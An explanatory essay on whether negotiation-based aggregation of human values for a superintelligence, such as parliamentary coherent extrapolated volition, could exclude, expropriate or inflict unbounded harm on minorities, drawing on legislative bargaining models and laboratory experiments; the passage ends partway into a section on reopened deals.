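# Can bargaining-based aggregation of human values expropriate or harm minorities?

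## Aggregating values by negotiation, and three ways a minority can lose

Value aggregation is the problem of turning many people's conflicting wishes into one set of instructions for an artificial intelligence. In some proposals, each person, group or moral view gets a delegate, usually a simulated agent, and the delegates bargain and vote until they settle on a plan for the AI to carry out. This process is modeled on a legislature. In formal theories of how legislators divide a budget, a bare majority often shares the money and everyone else gets nothing. A minority could fare much worse than that when the delegates are deciding the whole future instead of a budget.

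### Why anyone would negotiate

The main alternatives to bargaining are counting votes and adding up preferences. Counting votes gives weak and strong preferences the same weight. It also gives a solid majority, a bloc with more than half the votes whose members agree on everything, no reason to concede anything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this a dictatorship by majority.

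Adding up does register strength of feeling, but it needs a common unit. Economists describe how good an outcome is for someone with a number, its utility, and they can read these numbers off choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a coin toss between a good one and a bad one, the middling outcome lies exactly halfway between the other two on Ann's scale. Gambles fix the proportions of the scale and nothing else. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 describe Ann exactly as well as 0, 50 and 100, and no gamble that Ann or Ben might accept would show whose unit is larger. That matters as soon as somebody adds:

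| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ann's numbers × 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

With the original numbers, the compromise, Z, has the highest sum. Multiplying Ann's numbers by 1.5 changes nothing about what Ann wants, but it gives the highest sum to X, Ann's favourite and Ben's worst option. Negotiation avoids this problem. When Ann and Ben expect a coin toss between X and Y if talks fail, each only has to compare Z with that coin toss on their own scale, and both accept Z with or without the rescaling. For Ann, Z is worth 6 and the coin toss 5.5 before the rescaling, and 9 and 8.25 after it.

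One repair is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same variance, a standard measure of spread, before adding them. Newberry and Ord report that philosophers who studied such repairs for moral theories found this one the most promising, but it can fail when applied to people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) describes Bob, who gives the maximum utility to one option and the minimum to every other. Bob's utilities hardly vary, so rescaling raises the utility of his favorite to roughly √N, where N is the number of options. If 100 other people all rank that option last, and their utilities are spread evenly across their range, Bob still wins once there are more than about 120,000 options, and a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would choose among vastly more.

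Delegates in a negotiation get a fixed amount of influence and choose which issues to use it on, so nobody gains power merely by having extreme preferences. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add a moral argument for negotiation in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which is that no party simply imposes its view on the others if an AI's principles come from an agreement that the parties endorse after a fair process. How far that holds depends on the rules, since a majority can also impose its view by voting.

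### From one conscience to all of humanity

The best-known proposal in this line, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), originally involved no negotiation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. In one example, a man named Fred has decided to murder Steve and claims to be protecting others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he outgrew the hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Where people still disagree after such idealisation, the 2004 text leans towards restraint by requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

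Sceptics doubt that much agreement would emerge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the moralities of different cultures have no shared core. If so, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the AI treats the disagreements.

A method for treating them came from a different problem, how one person should decide when unsure which moral theory is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a "moral parliament" in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord and sketched it publicly in 2009, as Newberry and Ord recount. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes wins. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare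 counts, 30% to one that also counts pigs and other vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% to one that forbids pork outright. Kira would enjoy pork pie most. A hundred delegates in those proportions would probably settle on lentil curry, which few of them rank first and none strongly opposes.

Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* (2016) applies the parliament to humanity. The appeal is that a few people with strong feelings could prevail over many with weak ones. Vegans could use their influence to protect animals, since hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them. The entry also says this protection can fail. If 90% of humanity wanted badly enough to be god-emperors with licence to hurt artificial people, the remaining 10% would lose even in a parliament. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently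 published version of CEV* (2023) spells out the resulting design, parliamentary CEV, in which delegates for billions of humans, each with an idealised version of a person's values, negotiate and vote on what the superintelligence will do.

People, unlike moral theories, have wishes about one another, and some of those wishes are cruel. A utilitarian and a Kantian delegate disagree about Kira's dinner, but neither theory includes an instruction to make the other fare badly, and a theory does not suffer when it loses a vote. Even a theory under which wrongdoers should be punished is aimed at people outside the parliament. Cederborg's example of a cruel wish is a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve to be hurt as much as possible. Extrapolation protected Steve because Fred already disapproved of hatred, but it may not protect heretics whose persecutors still endorse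 the punishment on full reflection. In a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky conceded that under one choice of fallback, people who genuinely want others harmed gain outsized power.

Others, including Dale and Saad in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, have recommended parliaments for AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) mentions both delegates for stakeholders and delegates for moral theories, without distinguishing the two cases.

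Parliamentary CEV remains a proposal. The leading models of late 2026 get their values mainly from documents that their developers write. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI trains its models towards a Model Spec. OpenAI's staff draft and approve the Model Spec with some feedback from the public, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

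### The parts of a negotiation

The rules of any negotiation between delegates must specify four things. The feasible outcomes are the plans that delegates may choose. The proposer is the delegate who decides which plan goes to a vote. The quota is the number of yes votes a plan needs, such as three of five for a simple majority or five of five for unanimity. The fallback is what happens if no plan reaches the quota, which could be the status quo or something much worse. Each delegate judges plans by their utility for the person it represents. In the simplest models, it votes yes when a plan gives that person more utility than they can expect if the vote fails. The surplus is the total gain over the fallback that an agreement makes available.

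In a small experiment, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Negotiate*) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on talks between two copies of itself with opposing personas, such as one that wanted to minimise cost and one that wanted to maximise quality. The copies had up to seven turns to agree on an answer to a moral dilemma. Both had to agree, as judged by another model, so the quota was in effect two out of two. If they failed, the reward was zero, which served as the fallback. If they agreed, the reward was a single score for how well the final answer served an ideal the researchers call Collective Agency. How each persona fared was not scored separately, so a lopsided deal could in principle score as high as an even one.

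### Exclusion, expropriation and unbounded harm

As an example, five delegates, A to E, each represent one person. Each person starts with goods worth 10 units of utility, and owning nothing is worth 0. If the talks fail, everyone keeps their goods, so the fallback is the status quo. An agreement would create 30 more units to share, and a plan needs three votes to pass. For simplicity, we assume that goods are worth the same to whoever holds them.

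| Outcome | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present world and fallback | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exclusion of D and E | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expropriation of D and E | 26 | 26 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to E, with L = 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | −90 |
| Harm to E, with L = 1,000,000 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | −999,990 |

Exclusion means that a group receives none of the surplus but keeps what it had. A, B and C form a minimal winning coalition, a group with just enough votes to pass a plan, and split the 30 units among themselves. D and E stay at 10. This plan is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A rule that requires only Pareto improvements will therefore never prevent exclusion.

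Expropriation means that a group ends up with less than it had before the negotiation. If the rules also let delegates redistribute existing goods, the same three can take 9 units from each of D and E and share those 18 units along with the surplus, which brings each of the three to 26. D and E can lose at most the 10 units that each of them owns.

Unbounded harm has no such limit, and unlike "exclusion" and "expropriation", the term describes a procedure rather than an outcome. A procedure permits unbounded harm to a group if, for any loss L, there is some set of preferences under which it imposes a loss of at least L on that group. Suppose, setting the surplus aside, that the rules permit hurting E to any degree and that A, B and C would enjoy it. All four start at a utility of 10. As E's loss grows, the utilities of A, B and C rise steadily, peaking at 15 when the loss reaches L, so all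 three vote for a loss of exactly L. If L is 100, E ends at −90. If L is a million, E ends at −999,990, and A, B and C still gain only 5 each. Cederborg makes the general point that under plain majority voting, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything it liked to everyone else.

L is meaningful only if E's utility scale is fixed, because multiplying E's utilities by a thousand would make any loss look a thousand times larger. In the example, losing every possession lowers E's utility by 10. A loss of a million is then so bad that E would rather lose every possession for certain than run a risk of it greater than 1 in 100,000. The example also assumes that the rules set no floor, a level of welfare below which no permitted outcome may push anyone. With a floor at 0, E could never lose more than 10.

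### Loss compared with what, and when

Whether D and E lost anything in the exclusion case depends on the baseline. They end with 10 each, the same as they have in the present world, so by that measure they lost nothing. An equal division of all 80 units would have given them 16 each, so compared with that fair share they lost 6. If failed talks would have set off a conflict that left everyone with 4, then D and E each gained 6 compared with that outcome.

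If the fallback is bad enough, expropriation can count as an improvement for the people it harms. With a fallback of 4, D and E would vote for a plan that left them with 5, half of what they own today, and the plan would be a Pareto improvement over no deal. Theories of agreement still tend to measure gains from the fallback. Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit as doing better than one's best outside option, and the formula they favour, the Nash bargaining solution, multiplies the parties' gains over a non-cooperative baseline.

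Measuring losses from the present protects whatever people now hold, including what they should never have had. A slaveholder whose slaves are freed has suffered expropriation as defined above, so the term doesn't imply that the old holdings were just or unjust. Measuring from fair shares would address justice, but people disagree about which shares are fair. A commenter on the Arbital entry lists rival schemes, such as equal weight for every living person, weight according to present influence, and weight for the dead or for future generations. The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to act decently, and says people would justifiably object both to dividing all resources equally and to doing nothing.

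Whether a plan benefits everyone also depends on when the benefit is measured. Suppose the five consider a plan that picks one of them at random, leaves that person with nothing and gives the other four 20 each. Before the draw, everyone's expected utility is 4/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 0 = 16, well above 10. This figure already accounts for each person's dislike of risk, because the utility scale is defined by preferences over gambles. All five therefore vote yes, and the plan meets Levine and colleagues' definition of mutual benefit, which counts benefit in expectation. Yet the plan guarantees that one person will lose everything, though nobody knows who until the draw.

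Newberry and Ord have a related worry about settling votes by lottery. The merits a lottery has beforehand may seem less compelling after it picks an option that almost everyone rejected. In an ordinary legislature, the loser of such a draw can at least hope for compensation in next year's budget, but Parliamentary CEV, in the version Cederborg analyses, settles everything in a single vote.

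## How majority bargaining divides gains and losses

In the five-delegate example, A, B and C shared their gains evenly, but no rule required them to. Explaining who joins a coalition and what share each member gets requires a model of the bargaining. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) developed the most widely used one, in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, to describe legislators dividing public money among their districts.

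### The Baron–Ferejohn model

An odd number of delegates, n, have a surplus of 1 to divide, and a plan needs q yes votes. (The original model uses a simple majority.) Bargaining runs in rounds:

1. Chance picks one delegate as the proposer, each with probability 1/n.
2. The proposer names a share for every delegate. No share may be negative, and the shares may add up to at most 1.
3. Everyone votes on the plan as it stands. If at least q delegates vote yes, counting the proposer, the plan takes effect and the bargaining ends.
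4. If the plan fails, a new round begins with a new draw, and whatever the delegates agree on then is worth only d times as much to them.

The discount factor d, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a payoff keeps when agreement is delayed by a round. At d = 1, delay doesn't reduce payoffs. If no plan ever passes, everyone gets the fallback payoff of 0.

Delegates care only about their own shares, and they know the rules and each other's preferences. Their strategies are also stationary, meaning a delegate acts the same way whenever it faces the same situation, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

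The outcome follows from one unknown, the amount v that a delegate expects to get at the start of a round, before the draw. All delegates are in the same position at that point, so v is the same for each. If a vote fails, each delegate can expect dv from the next round, so it votes yes to any share of at least dv. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own. It picks q − 1 partners at random, offers each of them exactly dv, and offers the other n − q delegates nothing. The plan passes at once and hands out the whole surplus, so the n expected values must add up to 1, and v = 1/n. That gives:

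- each partner: d/n
- the proposer: 1 − d(q − 1)/n
- everyone else: 0

With five delegates, a quota of three and d = 1, the proposer gets 3/5, two partners get 1/5 each and the other two delegates get 0. The procedure treats everyone identically, so before the draw each delegate has a 1/5 chance of being the proposer, a 2/5 chance of being a partner and a 2/5 chance of being excluded. Each delegate's expected share is therefore 1/5 × 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/5 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/5, but two of the five still end up with nothing.

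The proposer's advantage persists in large assemblies. Under a simple majority with d = 1, the proposer keeps (n + 1)/2n, which is always more than half. If eight billion delegates bargained this way over the gains from a superintelligence, one of them would take about half of the gains and nearly four billion would get nothing.

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, gave delegates unequal numbers of votes and found that expected gains are usually proportional to votes. A group with a tenth of the votes can then expect about a tenth of the surplus on average, though it may well get none of it in a particular bargain.

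These even expectations depend on proposers seeking votes from the delegates who will accept the least. A delegate whom proposers habitually left out would expect little from the next round, so it would accept a small share in return for its vote, and a self-interested proposer would start including it. A solid majority breaks this mechanism, because its members have no reason to look for outsiders who would accept less.

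This result also depends heavily on the assumption of stationary strategies. Baron and Ferejohn proved that with five delegates and d between 7/8 and 1, strategies that depend on the past can sustain any division. Suppose everyone expects an equal split. If a proposer asks for more, a majority votes the plan down, and the next proposer offers the offender nothing. The same threats could sustain a plan that gives everything to one delegate. One objection to such strategies is that they require everyone to know the full history of the talks, which newly elected legislators may not. This objection is weaker for artificial delegates, which could keep perfect records. They might settle on a division much fairer or much less fair than 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0, 0.

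### Why the excluded get exactly zero

The excluded delegates get zero because step 2 forbids anything lower. The proposer doesn't need their votes and would take more from them if the rules allowed it. Banks and Duggan (2003) point out in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* that bargaining theory nearly always assumes that every possible deal is better for everyone than no deal. That assumption is reasonable when delegates are only deciding who gets a new bridge, but strange when they are deciding what happens to everything people already have.

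Suppose instead that a plan may push any delegate down to −L, where 0 is still what everyone gets if no plan passes. Assume also that whatever one delegate loses another can gain in full, and that delay scales losses and gains alike. The proposer again offers q − 1 partners dv each, but now it takes L from each of the other n − q delegates. Taking only moves utility around, so the shares still add up to 1 and v is still 1/n. The partners get d/n, exactly as before. The excluded delegates get −L, and the proposer gets

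1 + (n − q)L − d(q − 1)/n.

With n = 5, q = 3, d = 1 and L = 10, the shares are 20.6, 0.2, 0.2, −10 and −10. The two partners, who receive 0.2 each, get none of the 20 units taken from the other two members. They vote yes because refusing would put them back in the draw, where they can expect the same 0.2.

Unlike in the earlier example of unbounded harm, nobody here wishes anyone ill, but the proposer's greed still makes the victims' losses as large as the rules permit. If L is 1,000, two delegates lose 1,000 each and the proposer gets 2,000.6. Without a floor on losses, only physical limits on what can be taken protect the delegates. With no limit on L, the model has no equilibrium, because the proposer could improve on any plan by taking more.

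The same calculation applies to the five people who each owned 10 units and stood to share a surplus of 30. Each expects a gain of 6, so the proposer gives two partners 6 each, takes all 20 units from the other two, and ends up with 48. The partners have 16 each and the excluded two have nothing. In the even three-way split used earlier to illustrate expropriation, the partners had 26 each.

Bargaining can expropriate people even when there is no surplus. In Banks and Duggan's version of the model, any status quo can stay in place until delegates agree to change it. Suppose that five delegates already hold 1/5 each of a fixed total. A partner who votes no keeps 1/5 for now and can expect 1/5 later, so it will accept 1/5 to vote yes. The proposer gives two partners 1/5 each, which they already had, and takes the rest. The outcome is again 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0, 0, but this time the two delegates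 left with nothing lose everything they had. Banks and Duggan found that a positive status quo reduces the proposer's rent compared with a status quo of zero, because partners who lose less by waiting demand more, but this doesn't help the excluded delegates.

Usher (2010), in *Bargaining and Voting*, calls a bargain predatory if it leaves outsiders worse off than no bargain would. He quotes an early version of this worry from Henry Ireton, a supporter of Oliver Cromwell, who argued in 1647 that if natural equality gave every man a vote, it would equally entitle him to take another man's property. Ireton was thinking of the poor taking from the rich, but Usher notes that a majority defined by religion, language or race could take from a minority in the same way, provided its members can agree to vote as a bloc.

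### When taking destroys value

So far, every unit taken from one delegate has reached another. Real expropriation is usually wasteful, since confiscated farms get neglected and people hide what they have. In this model, that waste makes matters worse for nearly everyone instead of discouraging expropriation.

Let the proposer gain only half of what others lose, and keep n = 5, q = 3, d = 1 and L = 10. If the expected value v is now negative, partners will accept a loss, as long as it is no bigger than the one they expect from another round. The proposer therefore takes 10 from each excluded delegate and −v from each partner:

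- the proposer: 1 + ½(20) + ½(−2v) = 11 − v
- the two partners together: 2v
- the two excluded delegates together: −20

These add up to v − 9. They must also add up to 5v, since each delegate expects v beforehand. So 4v = −9, and v = −2.25. The proposer ends with 13.25, each partner with −2.25 and each excluded delegate with −10.

| Rules (n = 5, q = 3, d = 1) | Proposer | Each partner | Each excluded delegate | Expected beforehand |
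| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No losses allowed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| L = 10, nothing wasted | 20.6 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.2 |
| L = 10, half wasted | 13.25 | −2.25 | −10 | −2.25 |
| L = 1,000, half wasted | 1,250.75 | −249.75 | −1,000 | −249.75 |

Before the draw, all five delegates would have preferred never to negotiate. The partners vote for a loss of 2.25 each relative to the status quo because they fear being excluded in the next round, where each delegate has a 2/5 chance of losing 10 and the expected payoff is negative. When half of what is taken is wasted, each delegate's expected payoff v is (1 − L)/4 once the permitted loss L exceeds 1, so everyone's expected loss grows without limit as L grows.

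With stationary strategies, the delegates cannot all refuse every plan and stay at 0. If they all expected endless refusal, each would vote for any plan that gave it slightly more than 0. A proposer could offer that to two partners, take 10 from each of the other two and gain about 11. The plan would pass, so the expectation of refusal would be wrong.

*Majoritarian Incentives, Pork Barrel Programs and Procedural Control* (Baron, 1991) uses similar reasoning to explain how governments waste money. Its legislators consider a programme whose total cost T exceeds its total benefits B. Each district pays a tax of T/n, and the proposer decides where the benefits go. Each district's expected net gain is (B − T)/n, which is negative, so a partner accepts benefits of [dB + (1 − d)T]/n even though these don't cover its tax.

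Suppose five districts, with d = 1, vote on a programme that costs 10 and yields 5. Each district pays 2 in tax. The proposer gives two partners benefits of 1 each and keeps 3 for its own district. After tax, the proposer's district gains 1, the partners lose 1 each, and the two excluded districts lose 2 each. The programme passes by three votes to two, even though it destroys half the money put into it. Baron found that larger legislatures adopt more wasteful programmes, and that a wider range of wasteful programmes can pass when delay matters less to legislators.

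Chari and Cole (1995), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Pork Barrel Spending*, identify the voting quota as a related cause. When everyone pays for a project with concentrated benefits, its sponsor needs the votes of only half the legislature and so considers only half the costs.

Fear matters more in the tax example than in the previous one. If the partners were confident that the programme would never pass, they would demand at least 2 each to cover their taxes. That would leave the proposer with benefits of 1 against a tax of 2, so it would not propose the programme. The wasteful programme passes only if the delegates expect it, or another like it, to pass eventually. Where the proposer can take directly from chosen victims, such confidence would not stop it, because the victims' losses are more than enough to buy two votes.

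### Letting delegates amend the plan

So far, delegates could only accept or reject a plan, which legislators call a closed rule. An open rule lets them amend it first. In Baron and Ferejohn's version, a second delegate is chosen at random after the proposer presents a plan. That delegate can endorse the plan, which sends it to a vote, or offer an amendment. If the delegate offers an amendment, all the delegates choose between the two plans, and in the next round another randomly chosen delegate can endorse or amend the winning plan.

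An open rule, which lets delegates amend a proposal, seems to help minorities. The proposer can't be sure that the next delegate to speak will be one it has given a share, but it can reduce the risk of an amendment by giving shares to more delegates than the quota requires. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that open rules can produce wider coalitions and more equal shares, but also delay agreement. Baron also concluded in 1991 that fewer wasteful programmes pass when delegates can amend them.

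Much of this optimism disappears when delay is cheap, as Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, have shown. The 1989 analysis assumed that anyone willing to vote for a plan would also endorse it. But a delegate might prefer to amend a plan, given the chance, and still vote for it once somebody else has endorsed it, since voting it down would mean starting again. The proposer can exploit this by paying a few delegates enough to endorse and paying the rest of its majority only enough to vote yes. For 51 delegates who hardly mind waiting, the two rules compare as follows:

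| 51 delegates, d close to 1 | Closed rule | Open rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer's share | 0.510 | 0.269 |
| Delegates paid enough to endorse | none needed | 7, with 0.054 each |
| Delegates paid only enough to vote yes | 25, with 0.020 each | 18, with 0.020 each |
| Delegates who get nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Expected delay, in rounds | 0 | 6.1 |

The open rule nearly halves the proposer's share, but the money goes to other members of the majority, and just as many delegates get nothing. In the equilibria that Britz and Gersbach study, the same holds for any assembly of nine or more when d is close enough to 1. The number of endorsers and the expected delay are then both roughly the square root of n. Eight billion delegates would need about 89,000 rounds on average, and almost half of them would still get nothing.

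Their model also rules out negative shares. If it allowed them, proposers would have the same reason as before to take from the excluded. The excluded already vote no and amend the plan when they get the chance, so offering them −10 instead of 0 would not lose the proposer any votes or make an amendment more likely.

Amendments do widen the coalition if delay destroys enough of the surplus. With five delegates and d below about 0.3, so that each failed round destroys at least about 70% of the surplus, Britz and Gersbach's proposer gives everyone a share. At d = 0.3, it keeps about 0.45 and gives each of the others about 0.14. At intermediate values, losses from delay can outweigh the benefit of a wider coalition. With 51 delegates and d = 0.5, four rounds of expected delay shrink the expected surplus to a third, and even the delegates who aren't proposing would do slightly better, on average,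 under a closed rule. Software delegates that can finish a round in milliseconds would presumably have a d very close to 1, where the open rule helps the people left out least.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have run the Baron–Ferejohn game many times with real money. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in a paper also titled *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five students divide $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round. They ran four sessions under a closed rule and four under an open one, with fifteen divisions in each session. Under the closed rule, the model predicts that the proposer will keep $17, give two partners $4 each and give the other two nothing.

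Proposers took far less than that, keeping $8.30 on average in the plans that passed under the closed rule, where the next-highest share averaged $6.62. But they shared mostly with their partners, and they excluded others more often as the students learned the game. The share of closed-rule proposals that left two people with $2 or less between them rose from 11% in the first two divisions to 73% in the last two. Such proposals were rare under the open rule (4% in the last five divisions), although 44% of proposals there left one person with a dollar or less.

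Voters showed little sign of defending the excluded. Under the closed rule, they rejected all 66 first-round shares below $4, exactly the model's threshold, and accepted 113 of 118 shares of $5 or more. With a voter's own share held constant, neither the proposer's take nor the presence of people with almost nothing had a statistically significant effect on the vote.

*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018. Minimal winning coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers asked for more than they offered others, and most groups agreed without delay. Both experience and the chance to talk moved groups closer to the model's prediction. *Communication in legislative bargaining* (Baranski and Kagel, 2015) found that voters used communication mainly to compete for a place in the coalition,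 which increased the proposer's share.

In the pooled data, people retaliated after a failed vote against the proposer and the proposer's supporters, an important departure from the model's assumption of stationary strategies. Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers who expect retaliation may ask for less. This restraint depends on there being a next round, and in these experiments it operates between people who may well be in a coalition together a minute later.

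In all of those experiments, participants divided gains. Kim and Lim (2019), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, had 271 students in Hong Kong divide a loss instead. Each student started with 400 tokens. A group of five had to share a loss of 250 tokens, which grew by 20% of the original amount after the first failed round and kept growing with further failures. The best possible outcome for any student was to lose nothing.

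That ceiling allows many stationary outcomes, because a proposer who already loses nothing doesn't care how the others split the loss. In the most equal outcome, with five people and no cost of delay, the proposer bears nothing, two partners bear a fifth of the loss each, and the other two people bear three tenths each. In the most unequal outcome, one person bears the whole loss.

The students mostly chose very unequal divisions. Among the plans that groups of five passed by majority vote in the last five rounds, about a third put nearly the whole loss on one person, and about two thirds split it between two people. The plans that burdened one person spared four people, though a majority needed only three votes. Kim and Lim give a plausible explanation. A proposer who worries that voters will make mistakes wants a few spare yes votes, and when the group is dividing a loss, the proposer can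 get them by concentrating it on as few people as possible. Groups that needed everyone's consent spread the loss much more evenly.

### Why delegates may be less generous than people

Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested what causes the generosity. Three people divide a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needs only one other person's vote. If every proposal fails, each person gets a known default payment. The researchers varied the number of rounds from one to three, and in some versions the players knew in advance who would propose in each round.

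Suppose the game has three rounds and a known order, with Alice proposing first, Bob second and Carol third, and that their default payments are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of the prize. In the last round, Carol would offer Alice 0.2 for her vote, since Bob would require 0.3, and keep 0.8. In round two, Carol would therefore require 0.8 to vote for Bob's proposal, so Bob would also offer Alice 0.2 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore gains nothing by refusing in round one, and Alice can propose to keep the entire prize.

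In bargaining experiments, proposers took less advantage of a weak partner when the game had more rounds. The subjects were students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), whose average score on a standard mathematics test is 795, and at the University of California, Irvine, where it is 675. In one-round games, 86% of the Caltech proposals shared the prize with just one partner, always the weaker one, and asked for 77% on average for the proposer. In three-round games with a theoretically weak partner, proposers who shared with that partner alone asked for just over 50% on average, and 62% of those offers were equal splits. At Irvine, equal splits already predominated in two-round games, and in three-round games with a known order they made up 90% of offers to the weak partner alone.

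Most of these equal splits are between only two people, and the third gets less than 5% of the prize. In the Caltech three-round games, 23% of proposals gave all three players a meaningful share, and roughly 15% of all proposals were close to an equal three-way split. Complexity helped partners more than it helped the person left out.

Agranov and colleagues distinguish three conditions for exploiting a weak partner: the proposer must want to, the proposer must work out who is weak, and the weak player must realise their own weakness. The one-round games show that most people want to. In longer games, proposers lose track of who is weak, and voters who can't judge their own position start rejecting unequal offers. Given how people voted, the generous offers to weak partners were close to the best a proposer could do.

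A delegate that optimises perfectly, and knows that the others do too, would solve Alice's problem as easily as the one-round version. Carol's delegate would solve it too, and would accept a share of zero because it would correctly expect to get nothing by refusing. In the experiments, play moved towards the model's prediction as participants gained experience, and complexity had a smaller effect at Caltech. Both findings suggest that better reasoning makes outcomes less equal. The retaliation that Baranski and Morton found may also disappear if a single vote decides everything.

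Generosity that comes from people's values is different, because a faithful delegate would bring it to the negotiation. If enough people, on reflection, want nobody left with nothing, their delegates will vote that way however well they reason. The voting data from the $25 experiment make it risky to count on this, though the way students split a small sum may be weak evidence of what people would want for humanity as a whole. A dislike of inequality also doesn't always help those at the bottom. Kim and Lim cite work by Maria Montero showing that it can increase the proposer's share. A partner who is uncomfortable having more than the excluded delegates may settle for less, and the proposer keeps the difference.

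## Who sets the agenda, and whether deals can be reopened

So far, the proposer has been picked at random, and the talks have ended when a plan passed. A designer could instead let one delegate make every proposal, as committee chairs do in some legislatures, and let plans be revised after they pass. With both changes, the proposer can end up with everything, even though a majority approves every step.

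### One agenda setter, three rounds

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues analyse bargaining with a permanent proposer, called the agenda setter, in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), published as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023). The talks last a known number of rounds. In each round, the agenda setter proposes a plan, and the other delegates choose between it and the current fallback. The winner becomes the next round's fallback, and the last round's winner takes effect. The agenda setter has no vote and cannot commit in advance to future proposals.

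Suppose the agenda setter owns 10 of 100 units, and delegates B, C and D own 40, 30 and 20. Two of their three votes pass a plan, and a delegate with nothing at stake votes yes. If the delegates look no further than the vote in front of them, three rounds are enough to strip them all:

1. The agenda setter proposes to take B's 40 units. C and D lose nothing and vote yes.
2. It proposes to take C's 30. B has nothing left to lose, D keeps its 20, and both vote yes.
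3. It proposes to take D's 20. B and C vote yes.

Foresight doesn't protect B, C and D. If the proposals in the first two rounds failed, the original division would still be the fallback in round 3. The agenda setter would then take B's 40, leaving B, C and D with 0, 30 and 20. B therefore has nothing to lose in round 2, so the agenda setter can win the votes of B and D for a plan that leads to 0, 0 and 20. This means that B and C would end with nothing even if they rejected the proposal in round 1, so they have no reason to resist a plan that leads to D losing its 20 as well. The agenda setter makes the same three proposals as before, but this time B and C vote for all of them, including the ones that take their own shares.

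The general result rests on a property that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every outcome except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another outcome that both the agenda setter and a majority strictly prefer. Division problems are nearly always manipulable, because if any delegate has more than the permitted minimum, the agenda setter can take the excess and share it among everyone else, and everyone but the victim prefers the new plan. This applies whenever what people hold is scarce and at least partly transferable. Under any voting rule that gives no single delegate a veto, an agenda setter with enough rounds can get as close as it likes to its favourite outcome from any starting point.

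In division problems, the agenda setter gets exactly the division it wants in n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of voters and q is the quota. Each round can take the shares of the n − q delegates whose votes the plan doesn't need. Three rounds are enough for any quota up to two-thirds, ten for a quota of 90%, and a hundred for a quota of 99%. A very high quota therefore only slows the agenda setter down, and software delegates might complete a hundred rounds in less than a minute.

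The exact result has two technical conditions. People must not be indifferent across whole ranges of outcomes, and a delegate who is indifferent between the same two final outcomes must always vote the same way. Ali and colleagues give an example without the second condition, in which indifferent delegates vote yes in the last two rounds but no in all earlier ones. D then keeps its 20 units however long the talks last. Small bribes in the early rounds don't help the agenda setter, because everyone can see that the delegates who took them would lose them in the last two rounds. A designer could program delegates to vote this way, but B and C would gain nothing from it.

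"Favourite" here means favourite among the permitted outcomes. If the rules permit outcomes as low as −L, the agenda setter pushes every other delegate down to −L. In the single-vote version, the proposer did that only to delegates outside its coalition.

Agenda control also matters when delegates aren't dividing goods. Suppose they are deciding three or more separate issues, and each prefers plans closer to its own ideal point. For almost every arrangement of ideal points, the agenda setter can then get its own ideal, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the agenda setter's ideal is far from theirs. The agenda setter can't do this on a single issue, because a majority will refuse to move from the median delegate's ideal towards the agenda setter's. Parliamentary CEV puts every issue into one plan. Splitting the talks into single issues would limit the agenda setter, but it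 would also stop delegates from trading influence across issues.

Real chairs face courts, elections and rebellious colleagues, so the result is unlikely to hold in full in a parliament. But the evidence that Ali and colleagues cite points in the same direction. For example, Berry and Fowler show that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy.

### When today's division is tomorrow's fallback

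That model's result depends largely on its deadline, which makes the agenda setter's last offer take-it-or-leave-it. Many real decisions have no last round. Parliaments, for example, pass a budget every year, and last year's often stays in force if they can't agree on a new one.

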